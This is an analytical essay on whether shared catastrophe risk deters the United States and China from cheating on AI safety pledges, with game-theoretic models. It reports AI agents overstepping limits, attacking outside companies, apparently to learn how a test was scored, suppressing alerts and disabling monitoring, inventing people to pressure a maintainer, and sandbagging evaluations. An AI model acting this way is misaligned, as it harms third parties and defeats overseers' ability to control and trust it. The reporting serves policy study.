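# Shared catastrophe risk as a cost of cheating on AI safety pledges

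## What do AI safety pledges promise, and what would cheating mean?

An AI safety pledge is a promise by a state or a company to test its AI systems for danger, or to apply safeguards so that people stay in control of them. Developers and governments have made such promises since 2023, but all are voluntary and none includes a right of inspection. The United States and China have so far promised each other very little of this kind. If they promised more, each would have to consider that the other might be cheating in secret. In most agreements between rivals, a cheater gains at the other's expense, but an untested AI system could bring disaster on the state that built it as well as on its rival. The shared catastrophe risk is the chance of a disaster that harms both parties, whichever of them caused it. It is still unclear how far this risk can deter cheating.

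Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That was bad behaviour, but it would count as a loss of control only if OpenAI's staff had also been unable to reliably stop or correct the model. If a criminal uses an obedient AI system to attack a hospital's computers, that is a separate problem, which researchers call misuse.

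Safety testing is meant to find dangerous behaviour before it does damage. Testers measure what a system can do, for example whether it can break into a network or copy itself onto another machine. They also stage situations in which the system could disobey without apparent consequence, to see whether it does. Safeguards are the controls the developer then puts around the system, such as a sealed computing environment, a second AI model that reads its actions and raises an alarm, a rule that a person must approve certain steps, or a way to shut the system off.

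Keeping these pledges takes time and computing power, and can make a model worse at some tasks. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it only in March 2023, having spent much of the interval on testing and adjustment. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that teaching a model to behave as people wished lowered its scores on some standard language tasks, though they managed to reduce the loss. The filters that Sharma and colleagues (2025) built against one kind of misuse, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. A developer who skips such work saves months and frees computing power for the next model. Keeping a pledge requires giving up far more if it includes a promise to withhold a dangerous model altogether.

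### The pledges so far

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, partly because of problems controlling them. They also affirmed that developers have a particularly strong responsibility to test for such harm. The signatories otherwise agreed to cooperate and meet again, so it is hard to see what would count as a government breaking the declaration.

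Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for the levels of danger it would treat as intolerable, and to assess its models against them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the danger below the thresholds. By the end of 2025, the American evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

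Even a company's public conduct can be hard to judge against these commitments. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was honouring them. The companies had set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so both views were defensible.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed their own commitments under the country's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release and be more open about what the models can do. They did not adopt anything like the Seoul promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous.

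### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have pledged less to each other. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and that little further cooperation followed. Official talks on AI also lapsed after a last round in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

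China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first US-China session on AI took place that September, during a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi came to Washington days later. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this remark with the quieter work of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was proposing that the two countries notify each other of dangerous incidents.

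Bessent's proposal survived the summit, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the talks must not drift toward global governance. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Neither government accepted a limit on what it may build or a duty to test. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

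The governments left the details for November. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, reported that the Chinese side had found time too short in September. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what the next round might settle. The two sides would need to define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would also need rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

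Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least minimum safeguards but had not gone into what those were, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a firmer agreement, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call for coordination on AI risks and for human control, but no mention of a military undertaking.

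It is less clear whether the officials' round took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for it two days before the leaders met, and neither Bessent's remarks on his return nor the Chinese account mentions a session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A promise between the two countries to test their AI systems and keep them under control therefore remains hypothetical. So far they have an agreement to talk, a channel for warnings and, according to Bessent, an understanding about the use of AI in war.

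### What secret cheating would look like

Suppose the two countries did sign such a pledge. The crudest way to break it would be to skip the tests and report that they went well. A subtler way would be to test an early version of a model, then train it further and release the new version without testing it.

A developer could also falsify a test without altering any documents. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the user supplied a password. The models still did well on ordinary questions. An inspector without the password would conclude that such a model was capable but harmless.

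The most tempting way to cheat may be to keep an internal model undeclared. A company can profit from a system without releasing it, by using it for its own research or handing it to the military, and nobody outside has to know that the system exists. The Chinese companies promised to test models before release, which might not cover a model that is never released. Yet models can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's model got into the Australian service during internal training and evaluation.

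Safeguards can also fail without outsiders noticing. Monitoring takes computing power and human approval takes time, so an operator in a hurry may switch off the monitor or give the system wider permissions. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether anyone is reading an AI system's activity logs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for systems that would let governments verify each other's AI commitments, as Roytburg reported. Until those systems exist, each side would have to rely on spies, leaks and guesswork.

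A government could cheat even on the modest arrangement of September 2026 by not disclosing a serious incident it had suffered. Without an agreed definition of an incident, staying silent might not count as cheating, which is one practical reason to settle the definitions first.

Companies build most of the advanced AI systems in both countries, so a state's pledge is largely a promise about how those companies will behave. The state itself cheats if it orders a laboratory to skip its tests or signals that it won't check. But a company might also deceive its own government, which then breaks the pledge without having chosen to. The rival faces the same danger and falls just as far behind in both cases, but they differ in whose fear of catastrophe could have prevented the breach. A president who fears a loss of control over AI may keep government agencies in line and still fail to catch a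 company whose managers are focused on competition in the next quarter.

The difference also lets a dishonest government blame a rogue firm for a breach the government itself ordered. It is uncertain how closely either state would police its companies. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Trump wrote on the morning of the September summit, referring to the Department of Justice, but prosecutors usually act after a breach has happened.

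### Four outcomes and two games

A pledge between two parties can turn out in four ways. If both comply, both pay for testing and move more slowly, but the danger is lower. If both cheat, neither gains much ground on the other, and both face the danger from two untested programmes. If the United States cheats while China complies, the United States pulls ahead and China suffers a positional loss, which is what a complying state loses by falling behind its rival, apart from any catastrophe. Both countries are also exposed to the danger from the untested American system. If China cheats while the United States complies, the roles are reversed.

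Whether a state should keep its pledge depends on how it ranks these outcomes. Game theorists have studied two rankings in particular, which differ only at the top.

| What happens | Rank for state A in a prisoner's dilemma | Rank for state A in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A cheats, B complies | Best | Second |
| Both comply | Second | Best |
| Both cheat | Third | Third |
| A complies, B cheats | Worst | Worst |

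The prisoner's dilemma goes back to experiments by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can inform on the other. In this game, a state does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. Cheating wins a lead over a rival that complies and avoids falling behind one that cheats. Both states therefore cheat, although each would have preferred that both comply. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that was certain its rival would keep the pledge would break it.

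In an assurance game, a state prefers to comply if its rival complies, and to cheat if its rival cheats. The standard illustration comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of men set out to catch a deer, which they can do only if everyone stays at his post. When a hare runs past, one man leaves his post and catches it, and the others lose the deer. Rousseau thought the man would do this without hesitation. In later writers' versions, the hunter would rather have his share of the deer, but the hare is certain, and he cannot be sure that the others will stay at their posts when another hare comes by. He would stay at his own post if he had good reason to trust them.

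Robert Jervis brought the two games together in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a study of why states that want only to be safe end up arming against each other. In his account, even states that all prefer cooperation may abandon it for fear that another will do so first. Cooperation becomes more likely if mutual cooperation brings larger gains, if a state that cooperates alone loses less, if exploiting a cooperating partner brings smaller gains, or if mutual cheating does more harm. It also becomes more likely if each side has a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. In an assurance game, the required trust is the lowest probability of the rival's compliance at which complying is a state's better choice.

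In Jervis's scheme, shared catastrophe risk matters mainly because it reduces what a state gains by exploiting a partner that keeps its word. When the cheating involves an ordinary secret weapon, little reduces that gain. A state that hides a hundred missiles from a treaty's inspectors may worry about getting caught or about an accident in the silo, but the missiles chiefly endanger its rival, which is why the state wanted them.

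A state that hides an untested AI system keeps it on its own computers, perhaps with access to its own military networks. If people lose control of the system, the cheating state may be the first to suffer. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described out-of-control AI as a threat to both powers, at least in theory, though they disagreed about how likely it is. A cheating state would be risking its own population to get ahead. If the risk is large enough, and the state believes it is, cheating while the rival keeps its pledge drops from the best outcome in the table to the second best, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

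## Would a loss of control harm both countries?

An untested AI system clearly endangers the country whose computers it runs on, but it is less obvious how the harm would reach a rival across the Pacific. No loss of control has yet caused a disaster in either country, so the best evidence on where the damage might occur comes from a series of smaller incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI systems under test attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

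### Where the damage landed in 2026

The largest incident began at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps with little human direction, and gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them were using an unauthorised message board. Without being told to, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

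The incident harmed OpenAI as well as other companies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software server on 4 July. On 9 July an agent got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They also targeted OpenAI's internal networks again, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of its research computers.

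Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. If a cheating state had a similar accident, its rival might learn of it first. The losses this time were modest. The agents opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

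OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests. One model got into a working database, another scanned roughly 9,000 targets, and a third published a harmful software package that ended up on 15 real machines. Anthropic later put the number of incidents at four. All four happened in exercises from a single outside partner, and a configuration mistake had left those exercises connected to the open internet.

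The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar incident that month. It had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a live internet connection and without the developers' usual misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

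In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Its researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They got similar results from models made by companies other than Anthropic.

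These cases show harm crossing from one organisation to another, but none comes close to a catastrophe shared by nations. Hugging Face, Modal and OpenAI all have their headquarters in the United States, so even the largest incident stayed mostly among companies in the developer's own country. One of OpenAI's models did cross a national border when it entered the Australian Medicare service in June, but no disaster followed. It is debatable whether the July attack was even a loss of control. Nobody stopped the agents for eleven days because the people in charge did not know what the agents were doing, but OpenAI was able to shut the runs down once it found out.

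### What the attack cost OpenAI

The July attack harmed OpenAI mainly by delaying its work. The company locked away the weights of the internal model mainly responsible. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.) OpenAI also postponed training runs for its most advanced models and committed more computing power to monitoring.

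Legal pressure on OpenAI is still growing. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance that could endanger critical infrastructure. It wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

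California also wants $2,500 for each violation it can prove, so the total could be small or very large depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reported that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

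Only some of these harms would apply to a state that cheated on a pledge. A government programme that had to lock away its best model and postpone its next one would lose time, as OpenAI did. But a secret government programme would probably escape lawsuits, which depend on the incident becoming public and on a court willing to act against the developer.

### How harm could cross a border

A system that gets onto the internet can reach computers in any country. The developer's own machines are likely to suffer first, since the system starts there. After that, the damage depends on what the system is looking for. OpenAI's agents went to companies that might hold information about their test, and those happened to be American. The developer's country would probably suffer more from this kind of search, because an American system can most easily reach American services and a Chinese system Chinese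 ones. This is only a tendency, as the Australian case shows. China's filtering of internet traffic at its border might also slow a system moving in either direction, though a capable system might get past the filters without much difficulty.

An AI system could also spread by copying its weights to machines that its developer does not control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers published in February 2026, describes a laboratory study in which a model, when given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. At that time, models could not reliably complete other steps they would need to spread this way, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power.

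Copying a model's weights does no harm until the copy runs, and the damage starts wherever it runs. A large model needs many advanced chips, so the most likely places are the United States and China, whichever of them built it, and the developer's country is not especially exposed. People could also copy the weights. If the complying state's spies stole an undeclared model from the cheating state, they would bring the danger to their own country. The developer might also publish the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly independent AI systems among the ways people could lose control.

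Harm through shared software would probably be spread even more evenly between the two countries. American and Chinese programmers build on many of the same free software packages, and malicious code in one of them can reach everybody who installs the next version. The first victims are those who update soonest, wherever they live. The developer's country suffers more only if it relies more on that package. The harmful package that Claude published reached just 15 machines, and the maintainer stopped Mythos 5's attempt. Malicious code in a package that banks and hospitals in both countries depended on could do far more damage before anyone noticed.

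Damage to infrastructure, by contrast, depends on what the people who deploy an AI system let it access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that affect the danger: how important the connected systems are, what channels the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. A cheating state would most likely connect its new AI to its own power grid, banks or army. If it lost control of the AI, it would suffer the first and worst damage. The rival would suffer indirectly through trade and finance. It might also mistake a malfunction in the cheating state's military networks for the start of an attack, and respond.

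Suppose a state builds an AI system for attack, training it to break into a rival's power grid and giving it the tools and access to do so. If the state then loses control of the system, the rival, rather than the state itself, may be harmed first and perhaps worst. A state is also relatively likely to keep such a system secret.

The most extreme case is a system that no state can stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term loss of control for something close to this, where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical, and it also affects how the harm is shared. If governments could still regain control by shutting down data centres and cutting networks, the country with the most infected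 machines, which might well be the developer's, would suffer most of the disruption. If they could not, neither country could keep the harm out. The paper adds that even an irreversible loss of control would not always mean extinction, since people might survive in a dystopia or with no real say over their future. In any of these cases, a country would gain little from being harmed second.

### How seriously experts take the worst case

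According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers think human extinction is plausible. Others think such catastrophes are implausible, either because AI systems will never become capable enough or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

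The July incidents weaken both of the sceptics' arguments, though they don't refute either. According to the February report, AI systems could not yet operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require, and the relevant behaviour had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratories. In July, hundreds of agents jointly attacked a real company for about two and a half days.

Monitoring also worked poorly. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the agents reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had noticed an agent's message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring,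 as Boone noted.

A sceptic can still answer that people stopped the agents in every case. Holding out against governments determined to shut a system down would also be much harder than breaking into a company, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that an AI system could do it.

Some people close to the evidence are much more worried. One of the three outside investigators of the OpenAI incident called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. ABC News reported that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic has put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years at 10 percent. That figure is best read as one informed person's judgement, since nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate it.

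Shared danger may do little to keep states honest about their AI safety pledges. Confirmed accidents have mostly harmed the developer and a few other companies, and experts disagree most about the catastrophe that would certainly reach both countries.

### When the accident stays at home

An accident might not spread. If the cheating state keeps its system on an isolated network and notices the trouble early, it may lose some equipment and a few months of research. The rival loses nothing and may even benefit from the delay. Other accidents would cross borders but do much of their harm at home, as Chernobyl did.

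The risk of an accident discourages a state from cheating only through the harm that state expects to suffer itself, whether or not its rival suffers too. A contained accident adds nothing to the shared catastrophe risk, but the prospect of one can still discourage cheating, because the cheating state would suffer all the harm. A complying state has to worry about harm that reaches it from abroad. If the cheating state expects an accident with its attack system to harm mostly its rival, the complying state faces a serious danger that hardly restrains the cheating state. The risk deters cheating only if the expected harm to the cheating state outweighs the lead it hopes to gain.

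A government that trusts its isolated networks to contain its AI will expect little harm from cheating, but OpenAI's experience suggests that such trust can easily be misplaced. Its security team responded to the outage of 4 July by removing exposed passwords and rebuilding the server, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet.

A state that contains an accident has little reason to report it. A warning through the new incident channel would reveal the secret programme, and the state may see no benefit in getting help once the accident is over. The rival would then miss a lesson that might have prevented a similar accident in its own laboratories.

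Some losses of control might also happen too slowly to look like accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers cases where people passively cede control to AI and cases where a system works against its overseers. If a country handed its ministries and banks over to AI systems and could not take them back, it would probably suffer most of the harm itself.

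### Which pledges guard against a shared danger?

The danger is most widely shared when a pledge concerns loss of control, such as a promise to test whether an AI system obeys its operators or to keep monitoring it while it runs. Unless someone has aimed the system at the rival, there is no particular reason to expect the country that built it to escape harm. In severe cases, neither country could avoid it.

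Tests for dangerous misuse guard against harms that only sometimes reach both countries. If a state promised to check that its models will not help anyone make biological weapons and then skipped the checks, a terrorist might use one of the models to produce a contagious disease, and the epidemic could reach both countries wherever it began. Analysts told ABC News that terrorist attacks with the help of AI could endanger both the United States and China. But a criminal gang that used a model to extort money from hospitals would choose its victims, and they might all be in one country.

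The cheating state can reduce its own share of this danger by limiting who can use the model. If only its intelligence services have access, most of the harm may fall abroad, and some of it may be deliberate. The state loses this protection if it publishes the weights, because terrorists and criminals anywhere could use the model against either country.

Shared risk does the least to deter cheating on limits on military AI, because an autonomous weapon that works as intended harms the enemy, as a hidden missile would. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. If a state let an AI system decide when to launch them and it did so by mistake, that state would face retaliation. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to honour the 2024 understanding on nuclear launches.

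The November agreement on human involvement in major military operations falls between these cases. A government has good reason of its own not to let a machine start a major war, but much less reason to keep a person involved in each new operation once the war has begun, especially if it thinks it is losing battles because of the delay.

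## When does shared danger remove the gain from cheating?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) uses a small mathematical model to show how large the danger must be to outweigh the lead a state hopes to gain by cheating. It also shows why a danger above that level may not be enough to stop both sides from cheating. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance.

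### The RAND model

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries are developing AGI. Each chooses between a baseline approach and an accelerated one that gives up safety work for speed, without knowing what the other has chosen. These options are close to those of a state that has signed a safety pledge, though the model isn't about a particular treaty. The baseline approach amounts to complying, and secret acceleration amounts to cheating.

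Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller than A but still positive because the technology eventually spreads. If both comply or both cheat, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one cheats, the complying country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one cheats, each country's payoff also falls by c, which represents the danger they share. The simplest way to interpret c is as the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do to each country.

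A state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| State cheats | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival complies. By cheating, a state raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The gain from cheating, before counting the danger, is therefore

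g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Cheating on a complying rival pays only if g is greater than c.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. A state that cheats alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so g is 20. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each state, c is 10 when cheating creates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and 30 when it creates a 15 percent chance.

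| What happens | State's payoff at a 5 percent chance | State's payoff at a 15 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| State cheats, rival complies | 70 | 50 |
| Both comply | 60 | 60 |
| Both cheat | 50 | 30 |
| State complies, rival cheats | 30 | 10 |

At 5 percent, the lone cheater gets 70, against 60 for mutual compliance, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 percent, the cheater gets only 50, and the game is an assurance game. The game changes at 10 percent, where c equals g. At 15 percent, the cheater is still three times as likely as its rival to reach AGI first, but the lead is no longer worth the danger. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) also argues, without the mathematics, that going fast is not clearly good for a country even on selfish grounds.

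Only the danger that cheating adds belongs in c. In the model, mutual compliance carries no risk of catastrophe, but a tested system can also get out of control. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent when both states comply and 8 percent when one cheats, only the extra three percentage points should deter a cheater. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may also think that today's tests would do little about it, in which case c is small. Shared danger therefore deters cheating less when the pledged tests and safeguards are ineffective.

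Abraham and colleagues also assume that c is the same for both countries, which may not be true of a system built to attack the rival. If the expected harm from a loss of control is 30 for the rival but only 10 for the cheating state, that state will cheat, because its gain of 20 exceeds the harm it expects to suffer.

### Why mutual cheating remains stable

At a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, both states do best if both comply. But a state that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 30 by cheating too and only 10 by complying. Both payoffs include the cost of the shared danger, because the rival's untested system creates that danger either way.

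Making the catastrophe worse doesn't remove the gain from cheating against a rival that cheats. If c rose to 100, a state facing a cheater would get −40 by cheating and −60 by complying, so cheating would still be better by 20. Shared danger gives a state a reason not to cheat first, but in this model it gives no reason to comply once the rival is cheating. Abraham and colleagues likewise found, in every version of the game they analysed, that a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. They concluded that the United States and China would need ways to verify each other's conduct even if both thought the risks exceeded the rewards.

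### How much trust does a pledge need?

In practice neither state would know what the other was doing. Let t be the probability a state assigns to its rival's compliance. Cheating gains it g in either case, since it raises the state's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent against a complying rival, and from 25 to 50 percent against a cheating one. But the state's cheating adds the cost c only if the rival is complying. If the rival is cheating, the danger exists anyway. The expected cost of cheating is therefore t × c, and complying is at least as good when

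t ≥ g/c.

This ratio is the required trust. At a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, it is 20/30, or two thirds. At 25 percent, c is 50 and the required trust falls to 40 percent. At 5 percent, the ratio is 2. Trust is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no amount of trust is enough, and the situation is again a prisoner's dilemma.

Just past the switching point, the shared danger does little to discourage cheating. With an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, c is 22 and the game is already an assurance game, but a state does better by keeping the pledge only if it is at least 91 percent sure that its rival will keep it too. Few governments are that sure of what a competitor is doing in secret.

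How good verification must be depends on the same ratio. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be complying or cheating, and the chance of catastrophe from cheating is 15 percent. Washington would cheat, because it needs to be 67 percent confident that Beijing is complying and is only 50 percent confident. Now suppose inspectors catch 60 percent of cheaters and never accuse a state falsely. If they find nothing, Washington's confidence rises to about 71 percent, which is enough for it to comply. These inspectors could therefore sustain the pledge, provided Beijing has similar grounds to trust Washington. If the chance of catastrophe were 11 percent, inspectors would need to catch at least 90 percent of cheaters.

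Inspection also makes cheating less attractive. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating in time to speed up too, so that each again has an even chance of coming first. The cheater then gains nothing and still faces the danger. If timely discovery has probability d, the expected gain from cheating on a complying rival falls from g to (1 − d)g. At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a chance of timely discovery above 50 percent would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Without shared danger or some further punishment, discovery would have to be certain to remove the entire gain. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for considerable weakness in verification, even where fear alone could not deter cheating.

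*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of detecting cheating to a model of a mutual pause. The pause can hold if each country gains at least as much from it as it must spend to monitor the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. Mutual racing is also stable in the model, so good monitoring makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one.

Monitoring also has to give the other state time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that would risk a catastrophe to gain a decisive lead. If important states thought this plausible, agreements that relied on verification alone would become unstable. In the RAND model, such a state sees a g larger than its c. Inspectors might correctly report that the state was complying in March, but that would do little to protect others if it could break out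 in April and win before anyone reacted.

### If nobody builds, nobody loses

Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody will build AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers the case where both sides can agree not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If neither side builds it, each gets a payoff of zero.

A state that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control, and suffers a loss of size D if it doesn't. With a probability q of losing control, building alone is worth

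(1 − q)W − qD.

Building is worse than mutual restraint once q, the probability of doom, exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom. This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50 percent only if doom is as bad as winning is good. One reader of the post thought this might be roughly true for some leaders, who could hope that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. For most people, though, extinction is surely much worse than victory is good, so Ash's figure is too high.

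The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, even though losing is what advocates of racing fear most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, warned that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. But a state deciding whether to cheat on a faithful rival is in no danger of losing to it, because the rival isn't building anything. The state's payoff from not cheating is therefore zero. In the RAND model, by contrast, a state whose rival complies still has a 50 percent chance of coming second. Cheating lowers that chance to 25 percent, and the reduction is worth more when second place is worse.

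The right model depends on the pledge. If countries promise to test AI systems and keep safeguards on them, both still develop AI and one will still come second, as in the RAND model. A promise to withhold superintelligence altogether is closer to the LessWrong model. It requires a state to give up more, but it removes a motive for cheating, since no state has to worry about losing to a rival that keeps its word.

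The fear of losing matters again when a state is unsure whether its rival will keep its word. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom is 20 percent, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state does better by keeping the agreement only if it is at least about 44 percent confident that its rival will too. If losing is three times that bad, the threshold rises to about 62 percent. Aschenbrenner's worry therefore doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the agreement harder to keep, because a government that is terrified of coming second needs much better evidence that its rival will comply.

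### Does a bigger prize mean a bigger danger?

The RAND model treats the sizes of the prize and the danger as separate numbers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two are connected. People who want the United States to race typically assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else they imply.

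One consequence is a risk of war. A state that expects a rival's AI project to make its own nuclear deterrent useless may attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. The rival could avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide.

The assumptions also make a loss of control more serious. If a state built a system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces and then lost control of it, the system would threaten that state's survival. Katzke and Futerman think a loss of control also becomes more likely. A lead is decisive only if capabilities improve very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Sudden improvement would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would draw researchers away from that work.

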